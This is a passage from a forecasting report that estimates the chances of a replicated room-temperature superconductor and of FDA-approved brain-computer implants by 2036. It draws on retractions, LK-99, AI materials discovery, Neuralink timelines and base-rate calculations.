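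Later forecasters were more careful to separate the goal of room temperature from that of ordinary pressure. In *The current status and future development of high-temperature conventional superconductivity* (2024), Eremets, who had led the work on hydrogen sulfide, called room-temperature superconductivity "highly probable" in the near future and expected research to move towards ordinary pressure afterwards. Room-temperature superconductivity may already have been achieved under high pressure, but the expected move towards ordinary pressure has not happened.

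### Retractions and LK-99

In 2020 Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester reported superconductivity at 15 °C and 267 GPa. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2022. In March 2023 the group reported that a lutetium compound seemed to superconduct at room temperature and a much lower pressure. *Nature* retracted that paper in November. Eight of its 11 authors, not including Dias, had asked for the retraction, saying that the paper misdescribed the materials, measurements and data processing, according to the editor's note on a story by Conover and Riordon.

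In July 2023 a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a lead compound containing copper, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and well above room temperature. Unlike the earlier claims, this one was cheap to test, and laboratories around the world tried within days. On Manifold, the market probability of a successful replication rose to about 50% at the start of August, after a Chinese team posted a video of a partly levitating flake and a theorist published calculations that looked encouraging. It fell to a few per cent by the middle of the month, after researchers found that an impurity, copper sulfide, could explain the sudden drop in resistance, and that pure LK-99 was an insulator.

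The traders corrected themselves quickly, but their peak price was hard to justify. Suppose a new claim of this kind starts with a 5% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise that to even odds, new evidence must be 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A video of partial levitation is much weaker evidence than that, because ordinary magnetic materials can also partially levitate. Because the claim was false, a forecaster who stayed at 5% would have had a Brier score of 0.0025, against 0.25 for one who said 50%.

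### The records of 2025 and 2026

Song and colleagues have much better evidence than Dias or the LK-99 team had. They predicted the lanthanum-scandium hydride by computer, then made it by squeezing the ingredients between diamonds and heating them with a laser. Superconductivity began at 271–298 K, depending on the sample, and in two samples the resistance fell to around zero. A strong magnetic field lowered the transition temperature by about 11 K, as it should in a superconductor. But the samples were only 10–20 micrometres across, too small for the team to detect the expulsion of magnetic fields, which is the other standard test.

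The 13 experimental runs all came from one collaboration, so they aren't independent replication. *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* (2026) describes mixed results for similar materials. One group found no high-temperature transition in hydrogen sulfide at pressures up to 192 GPa. Another found nearly the same transition temperature, about 80 K, in lanthanum hydrides with very different amounts of hydrogen, which is odd if the hydrogen causes the superconductivity. Song and colleagues, however, reproduced the earlier lanthanum hydride result, at 248 K. High-temperature superconductivity in these hydrides is probably real, but one team's result at 298 K is less certain. In late November 2026, Naru News' *What is superconductivity?* still described room-temperature superconductivity as unconfirmed.

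The lanthanum-scandium hydride also began to break down when the pressure fell below about 194 GPa, so nobody could use it in a wire. Deng and colleagues tried to keep a high-pressure state after removing the pressure. They squeezed Hg1223 at 10–30 GPa, cooled it to 4.2 K and released the pressure suddenly. One sample's transition temperature was 158 K under pressure and 151 K afterwards, 18 K above the old ambient-pressure record. Science News (2026) reports that the study did not confirm zero resistance but describes the result as credible because Hg1223 is a known superconductor.

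This method may be hard to extend to room temperature. The trapped state survived for at least three days at 77 K, but warming a sample to room temperature lowered its transition temperature from 147 K to 143 K. A trapped room-temperature superconductor would have to remain stable indefinitely at the temperature that weakens the present one. Deng and colleagues also saw a hint of a transition at 172 K in one sample, but it disappeared when they cooled the sample again, and they could not reproduce it.

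### Is there anything to find?

The waiting-time formula assumes that a solution exists, but it is uncertain whether a room-temperature superconductor is possible. In *The path to room-temperature superconductivity*, Prasankumar, Julian and colleagues (2026) argue that no physical law forbids one, and cite an estimate that puts the upper limit for superconductivity near 1,000 K. They think success is closer than ever, although they admit that progress has largely stalled. They have a financial reason to be optimistic, since an investment company's fund paid for the work and they list several related patents and patent applications.

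Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, reach a much gloomier conclusion from calculations on more than 20,000 metals. In a conventional superconductor, vibrations of the atoms bind electrons into pairs. A standard formula estimates the transition temperature:

T = (ω ÷ 1.20) × e^(−1.04(1 + λ) ÷ (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ)))

Here ω is an average frequency of the vibrations, expressed in kelvins, λ is how strongly they affect the electrons, and μ, usually about 0.1, allows for the repulsion between electrons. With the highest realistic ω, about 1,800 K, and a λ of 2, the formula gives about 260 K, not far below room temperature. But materials with very fast vibrations usually have a small λ, and a λ of 0.5 at the same ω gives only about 22 K.

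Gao and colleagues found that the best compromises were two lithium hydrides, one with silver and one with gold, predicted to superconduct at roughly 80–115 K. They call room-temperature superconductivity of this kind at ordinary pressure "extremely unlikely". Their suggested limit is not firm, since *Predicted high-Tc superconductivity above 130 K in metastable cubic MH4 compounds* (2025) predicts a higher temperature. In the laboratory, no hydride has superconducted above 20 K at ordinary pressure, according to *Superconductivity in MgHCu3 perovskite revisited* (2026). The same paper explains that hydrogen can tunnel through a crystal even at low temperatures, which makes it very difficult to keep an unstable hydride from changing into another material.

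The calculations don't apply to copper oxides such as YBCO and Hg1223, which hold the records for superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure and for which physicists have no accepted theory. If a room-temperature superconductor exists, it may well belong to a similar family, and nobody can yet search for such a family reliably by computer.

### What AI has changed

AI has made it much easier to propose new materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of which should be stable, meaning that each has no more energy than any mixture of other known compounds made from the same elements. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri then examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many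 were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for any practical use.

Making the materials is also harder to automate than it first seemed. On the same day as the GNoME announcement, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had often mistaken known compounds, in which two metals share the same positions at random, for new ones in which each metal has its own positions. The Berkeley team replied that it had meant to show that a robot could plan and carry out syntheses. Even if that was its aim, counting the 41 compounds as new materials would mislead anyone estimating the pace of discovery.

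In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that scientists in a company's materials laboratory who used an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. A forecaster who had raised an estimate because of these results should have lowered it again.

Investors have since put large sums into automated laboratories. Periodic Labs, a start-up, raised $300 million in 2025 to combine AI with robotic experiments. In December 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for an automated materials laboratory in Britain, with superconductors among its targets. ECOticias' *The search for room-temperature superconductors just got a huge boost* (2026) reported in July that AI had helped find two new superconductors.

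Researchers have predicted many more superconductors than they can make. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) counts thousands of predicted high-pressure superconductors but only a few dozen that researchers have made and measured. Prasankumar and colleagues find that theorists usually check whether a predicted crystal would hold together when its atoms vibrate, but seldom whether it would turn into other compounds. Better AI models could help with the second check, and robots could try more recipes, but neither can help if the material can't exist.

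### A room-temperature superconductor by 2036

The claim is that by the end of 2036, at least two groups independent of the discoverers will have published measurements showing that the same material has zero resistance and expels magnetic fields at ordinary pressure and 293 K or above. Retracted papers don't count.

The waiting-time formula, counting from 1911, gives 10/125, or 8%. Past jumps give a second base rate. The record at ordinary pressure has jumped by about 70 K once in 115 years, in 1986–87, which implies a 15% chance of another jump at least as large within ten years. But the record must now rise by 142 K, twice as far. If a jump of that size is a quarter to half as likely as one of 70 K, the chance is 4–8%.

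Neither figure reflects the failure to find a promising candidate among 20,000 metals. If that failure is twice as likely when no discovery will be made by 2036 as when one will, the 8% falls to about 4%. The table gives a separate estimate based on judgements about the remaining steps.

| Step, assuming that every step above it has succeeded | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suitable material can exist and last long enough to measure | 15% | 35% | 60% |
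| Someone makes it by the end of 2034 | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Two other groups confirm it by the end of 2036 | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| Product | 0.2% | 2% | 8% |

The two methods give 4% and 2%, so 3% is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 0.2–8%. AI matters more here than in the search for a new particle, because faster calculations and robots could let people test more materials. If the chance is 5% with a large research speed-up and 1.5% without one, and the speed-up again has an illustrative 40% chance, the weighted average is 2.9%.

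### Commercial use

The second claim is that by the same date, a company will be selling a product that relies on a material that superconducts at ordinary pressure and at 293 K or above. Samples sold for research don't count.

If someone makes the material between 2027 and 2034, with every year equally likely, it will have an average of six years left to reach the market. The histories that Gross and colleagues studied give a base rate of 31% for reaching the market within ten years. If that chance accumulates evenly, it is about 18% after six years. But those histories leave out failures, so 10% seems a better estimate for a new material.

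| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated superconductor by the end of 2036 | 0.2% | 3% | 8% |
| Product on sale by then, if so | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Both | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |

The high figure of 25% allows for the possibility that the material is easy to make and in great demand. A small sensor needs only a thin film, so it could reach the market years before a power cable.

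Specialists also expect a long wait. *How Close Are We to Superconductors That Are Actually Practical?* (Lee, 2026) quotes Hanyu Liu, one of Song's co-authors, who thinks a room-temperature, ordinary-pressure superconductor for consumer electronics is unlikely within 10 to 15 years. The materials scientist Zi-Kui Liu declines to give a date, because a useful material must also carry large currents, withstand magnetic fields and be strong, affordable and possible to mass-produce. The 0.3% is consistent with both views, though neither man gave a probability.

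The next table shows what should change the 3% estimate for a replicated superconductor.

| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent group confirms superconductivity above 290 K in lanthanum-scandium hydride under pressure | 50% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Someone makes a hydride that superconducts above 77 K at ordinary pressure | 10% | 8% | 2.4% |
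| A replicated record at ordinary pressure passes 200 K | 5% | 20% | 2.1% |

Confirming the 298 K result would probably get the most attention, but it should barely change the forecast, because physicists already have good evidence that hydrides can superconduct at high temperatures under enormous pressure. A hydride that superconducted without that pressure would be more informative, even at a much lower temperature.

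## Forecasts about brain-computer interfaces

Brain-computer interfaces already work in research trials, so Altman's forecast of "true high-bandwidth" ones is about how good they will become and who will be able to get one. Anyone judging the forecast would first have to choose a measure of bandwidth, and the usual measures can give conflicting results for the same implant.

### From neurons to words

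An implant's electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and software called a *decoder* works out what the person is trying to do. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a paralysed man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech movements.

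When the man tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. To move a cursor, he imagines moving his hand, and other decoders turn his brain activity into movements and clicks. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and kept a full-time job.

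### Three measures of bandwidth

Engineers often measure brain-computer interfaces by the number of electrodes, because more electrodes can record more neurons, but users care more about words per minute. A third measure, bits per second, is how much a person's choices narrow down the possibilities each second. For example, choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options every second conveys ten bits per second.

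More electrodes do not necessarily make speech decoding faster. Three research systems with 253 or 256 implanted electrodes have decoded speech at about 31, 62 and 78 words per minute, and the slowest made by far the fewest errors. The user of the slowest system, a man with ALS, went from about 30 words per minute to more than 50 without new electrodes after he stopped trying to make sounds and only mouthed the words.

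In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) assume that a word has five characters and that each character carries about one bit of information, because English is predictable. Under these assumptions, the man's average of 56 words a minute in daily use is about 4.7 bits per second. He controlled a cursor with the same electrodes at 2.9 bits per second.

Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, reported in 2024 that its first user had controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second through an implant with 1,024 electrodes. The company gave a figure of about 10 for an ordinary mouse on the same test. But *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for a mouse, so a forecast in bits per second must also specify the test.

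### Is ten bits per second the limit?

Musk has said that Neuralink's purpose is to fix a "bandwidth problem", because communicating through the fingers is too slow. Zheng and Meister disagree. They estimate that people type, play video games and memorise at roughly 10 bits per second, although the eye alone takes in about a billion. They predict that Musk's brain would also communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of Neuralink.

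Their best evidence comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One champion inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, and his hands did little during that time. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second.

The exact limit depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits per second when counting sounds and 13 when counting words. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would give a vastly higher rate, but called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

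Angle replies in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that a slow output can still require detailed recording. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle also argues that people want to see and move, not just receive descriptions and give commands. Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants with high data rates, and so has a commercial interest in this view, but the number-plate argument is sound.

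In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that people might have a faster stream of thought that nobody has measured. But a person would still have to confirm which thoughts to send. The brain may prepare several words before someone settles on one, and a better implant would pick up more of the rejected words.

A limit near the speed of conversation hardly matters for people who can't speak, because reaching it would restore what they lost. It matters much more for healthy people, who can already type. The New York Times describes a study in which 168,000 volunteers typed 51 words a minute on average, only slightly slower than the best speech implant.

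### Musk's dates

Musk has repeatedly given dates for Neuralink, often with the condition that regulators agree.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | A product for severe brain injuries on the market in about four years | None on sale |
| April 2017 | Usable by people with no disability in about 8 to 10 years | Not yet, with the later date still to come |
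| July 2019 | First human implant by the end of 2020 | January 2024 |
| November 2022 | First human implant in about six months | January 2024 |
| Mid-2024 | More than 1,000 implants achievable in 2026 | Just over 30 people |

The last forecast comes from Basenor's *Neuralink in 2026*, which calls it an optimistic target. The two forecasts of the first implant allow a better test. Musk forecast in 2019 that it would come within 17 months and in 2022 that it would come within six, but it took 54 and 14 months, or about 3.2 and 2.3 times as long. Multiplying the 8 to 10 years forecast for healthy users by these factors gives a date between about 2035 and 2049, though two forecasts of one event are a weak basis for a correction.

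Regulators caused some of the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected Neuralink's first application in 2022, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials*, and allowed human testing in May 2023. But a forecast that a device will be in a patient by a given date already includes the time needed to get permission.

### Kurzweil's nanobots and Japan's interface

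Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes perfected high-bandwidth connections to the brain in 2029, along with implants that improve memory and reasoning. In later books he expects that in the 2030s tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels will connect it to the cloud. None of these forecasts is due yet, but volunteers rated only 30–42% of his forecasts for 2009 as at least weakly true. Nobody has put such a robot in a person. If someone did so in 2027 and approval took nine years, which is typical for the implants discussed below, it would be approved in 2036, leaving little of the 2030s for wide use.

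Japan's 1992 panel expected "an interface directly connecting the brain and a computer" to be developed by 2020. Yokoo lists the forecast as partially realized by the end of 2009, a label that assessors could apply leniently. The table shows how four stricter versions of it would have fared.

| What the interface must do | First achieved | The 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person move a cursor with implanted electrodes | 2004 or earlier | At least 16 years too late |
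| Work at a user's home without researchers | 2016 | Four years too late |
| Turn attempted speech into text with a large vocabulary and under 5% errors | 2024 | Four years too early |
| Have full US approval as a permanent implant | Not yet | Wrong |

A forecaster who gave 80% to "developed by 2020" would have a Brier score of 0.04 under the first two wordings and 0.64 under the other two.

A verdict of "partially realized" can also look too generous later. The same panel expected circuits connected to nerve or brain cells to provide artificial eyesight by 2019, and the assessors marked this as partly realized too. Companies sold retinal implants, but Zheng and Meister report that the users remained legally blind and that the main companies have gone out of business, leaving patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes.

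### Trends in recording and decoding

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s. At that rate the number grows 2.5-fold in ten years. A 2022 update by Anne Urai and others found faster growth, with a doubling time of about five years for electrodes and under two for optical imaging. The electrode rate would mean a fourfold increase in a decade. But these recordings come mostly from animals, and optical methods usually require genetically modified neurons, so neither trend gives a date for a human implant.

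Speech decoding has a shorter but more relevant record. Before it worked well, people typed about 8 words a minute with a brain-controlled cursor and 18 by imagining handwriting, according to *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. The table draws on Card and colleagues, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, and a 2021 result from the University of California, San Francisco. Its last column multiplies speed by accuracy.

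| Year | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Word errors | Correct words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 | 15 | 26% | 11 |
| 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | 24% | 47 |
| 2023 | About 1,000 | 78 | 25% | 59 |
| 2024 | 125,000 | 32 | 2.5% | 31 |
| 2026, with voice | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% | 30 |
| 2026, silent | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% | 48 |

Accuracy has improved greatly since 2023, but the number of correct words per minute has hardly changed. The improvement is still important because text with every fourth word wrong is hard to follow. Further gains in accuracy will be small, and matching the 160 words a minute of natural conversation would require about three times the speed of silent speech in 2026.

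These tests also slightly overstate the technology's performance, because the users copied sentences from a screen. In the 2026 participant's daily use, 53% of sentences were completely correct from the start, and he corrected another 13%. He rated a further 26% as mostly correct. Each result comes from one person, and the 2024 and 2026 rows describe the same man.

### How many people have implants

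The number of people with implants is growing, but from a very low base. The table gives running totals where companies have published them.

| Company | By 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | 1 in January 2024 | 7 in June, 12 in September | 21 enrolled in January, over 30 in November |
| Synchron | 10 | – | – |
| Onward | – | 5 in June | – |
| Paradromics | 0 | 1, briefly, during other surgery | First long-term users |

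Most of the figures for mid-2025 come from Cavuoto's *BCI Competitors Race to Rack Up Human Participants* (2025), which puts Neuralink far behind Blackrock Neurotech, an older company that has supplied electrodes for many university trials. The totals mix different devices. For example, Synchron's electrodes sit inside a blood vessel, and Onward's system also stimulates the spinal cord. The January 2026 figure, from IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*, is the number of people enrolled, some of whom may not yet have had surgery.

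The number of Neuralink users more than doubled between September 2025 and November 2026. If it keeps doubling every year, the company will pass 1,000 users around the end of 2031, five years later than Musk's target. But clinical trials limit how many people can take part, so the number of users will probably depend more on regulatory approval than on this trend.

### From first patient to approval

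New software can quickly improve a decoder, but a company must also show that surgery is safe and that the device lasts. The company usually begins with a small feasibility study, then runs a larger *pivotal* trial to support an application to sell the implant. These are the waits for five earlier devices.

| Implant | First patient | US approval | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochlear implant for deafness | 1961 | 1984 | 23 years |
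| Deep brain stimulation for tremor | 1987 | 1997 | 10 years |
| Vagus nerve stimulation for epilepsy | 1988 | 1997 | 9 years |
| Responsive brain stimulation for epilepsy | 2004 | 2013 | 9 years |
| Argus II retinal implant | 2006 | 2013, humanitarian exemption only | 7 years |

The median is nine years. The fourth device is the closest comparison because it also records from the brain through implanted electrodes. It took about eight years from the start of its pivotal trial to approval.

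In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to start LINK, which the company calls the first US pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* notes that the permission covers a trial, not sales. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) says that LINK will follow participants for 24 months. If Neuralink takes two years to recruit them and the FDA takes one year to review the results, approval could come around the start of 2032. If approval instead comes eight years after the FDA allowed the trial, it will come in late 2034.

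LINK tests control of digital devices, while speech implants are at an earlier stage. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant had held a live phone call with her grandchildren through its implant. She was part of an early feasibility study, which the company opened to people across the United States in October. Neuralink also has a speech trial, called VOICE, in which the implant has produced audible words in the voice a patient had before their illness (Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*).

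### An approved implant that restores speech

The claim is that by the end of 2036, the FDA will have given premarket approval, its most demanding kind, to a permanent implant that turns attempted speech directly into text or sound. Typing with a brain-controlled cursor doesn't count, so LINK alone could not make the claim true. A clearance like the one Precision Neuroscience received in 2025, which covers electrodes left in place for up to 30 days, doesn't count either.

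Three of the five earlier implants won full approval within ten years of the first patient, which is about the time Paradromics has left. Laplace's rule gives (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. But the list leaves out implants that never won any approval. If there was one of those for every implant that did, the chance for a single company halves to 29%. Two independent companies would have a 49% chance between them, though a safety problem at one would probably slow the other. The waiting-time formula gives 10/32, or 31%, counting from the first implant intended to restore speech, in 2004.

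The table gives a separate estimate from the remaining steps. The inputs are judgements.

| Step, assuming that every step above it has succeeded | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech implant enters a pivotal trial by the end of 2030 | 65% | 85% | 95% |
| The trial shows enough safety and benefit by mid-2035 | 35% | 55% | 70% |
| The FDA gives full approval by the end of 2036 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
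| Product | 14% | 37% | 60% |

The methods roughly agree, so 35% is a reasonable central estimate, with a range of 14–60%. The second step is the most doubtful, partly because electrodes can move or stop working, and people with ALS may die or become too ill to finish a trial. AI should improve decoders, but it can't shorten a two-year follow-up. The average is still 35% if the chance is 40% with a great speed-up in research and 32% without one, again using an illustrative 40% chance of the speed-up.

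### An approved implant for healthy people

The second claim is that by the same date, the FDA will have approved a brain-reading implant for adults with no disease, injury or disability. Contrary Research reports that Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once it has shown consistent safety. The FDA approves some devices for healthy people, such as breast implants, so it could in principle approve an implant for enhancement.

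The five earlier implants have been available for a combined 126 years, and none has been approved for healthy people. If a brain-computer interface reaches patients in 2032, it will have about four years to win that approval, and the waiting-time formula puts the chance at 4/130, or 3%. This may be too low, because the makers of the earlier implants weren't aiming at healthy users, or too high, because the calculation assumes that a medical version arrives in time.

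| Step, assuming that every step above it has succeeded | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA fully approves an implant for some medical use by the end of 2033 | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| A company starts a pivotal trial in healthy people by early 2034 | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| The FDA approves it for them by the end of 2036 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Product | 0.05% | 0.6% | 3.5% |

The central estimate of 1% falls between the results of the two methods. The last step is so unlikely because brain surgery carries a small risk of bleeding or infection, and a healthy person who can already type and talk has little to gain from an implant. Much faster research might produce a more useful one. The estimate is 1.6% with that speed-up and 0.6% without it, which averages to about 1%.

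| Event by the end of 2028 | Chance of the event | Claim | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speech implant enters a pivotal trial | 50% | Speech | 47% | 23% |
| The FDA halts LINK over safety | 10% | Speech | 20% | 37% |
| The FDA allows a long-term implant trial in healthy volunteers | 3% | Healthy people | 12% | 0.7% |

The table doesn't include new records for electrode count or words per minute. Speech implants are already worth having for people who can't speak, and for healthy people the benefits of even a much faster one would still have to justify the surgery.
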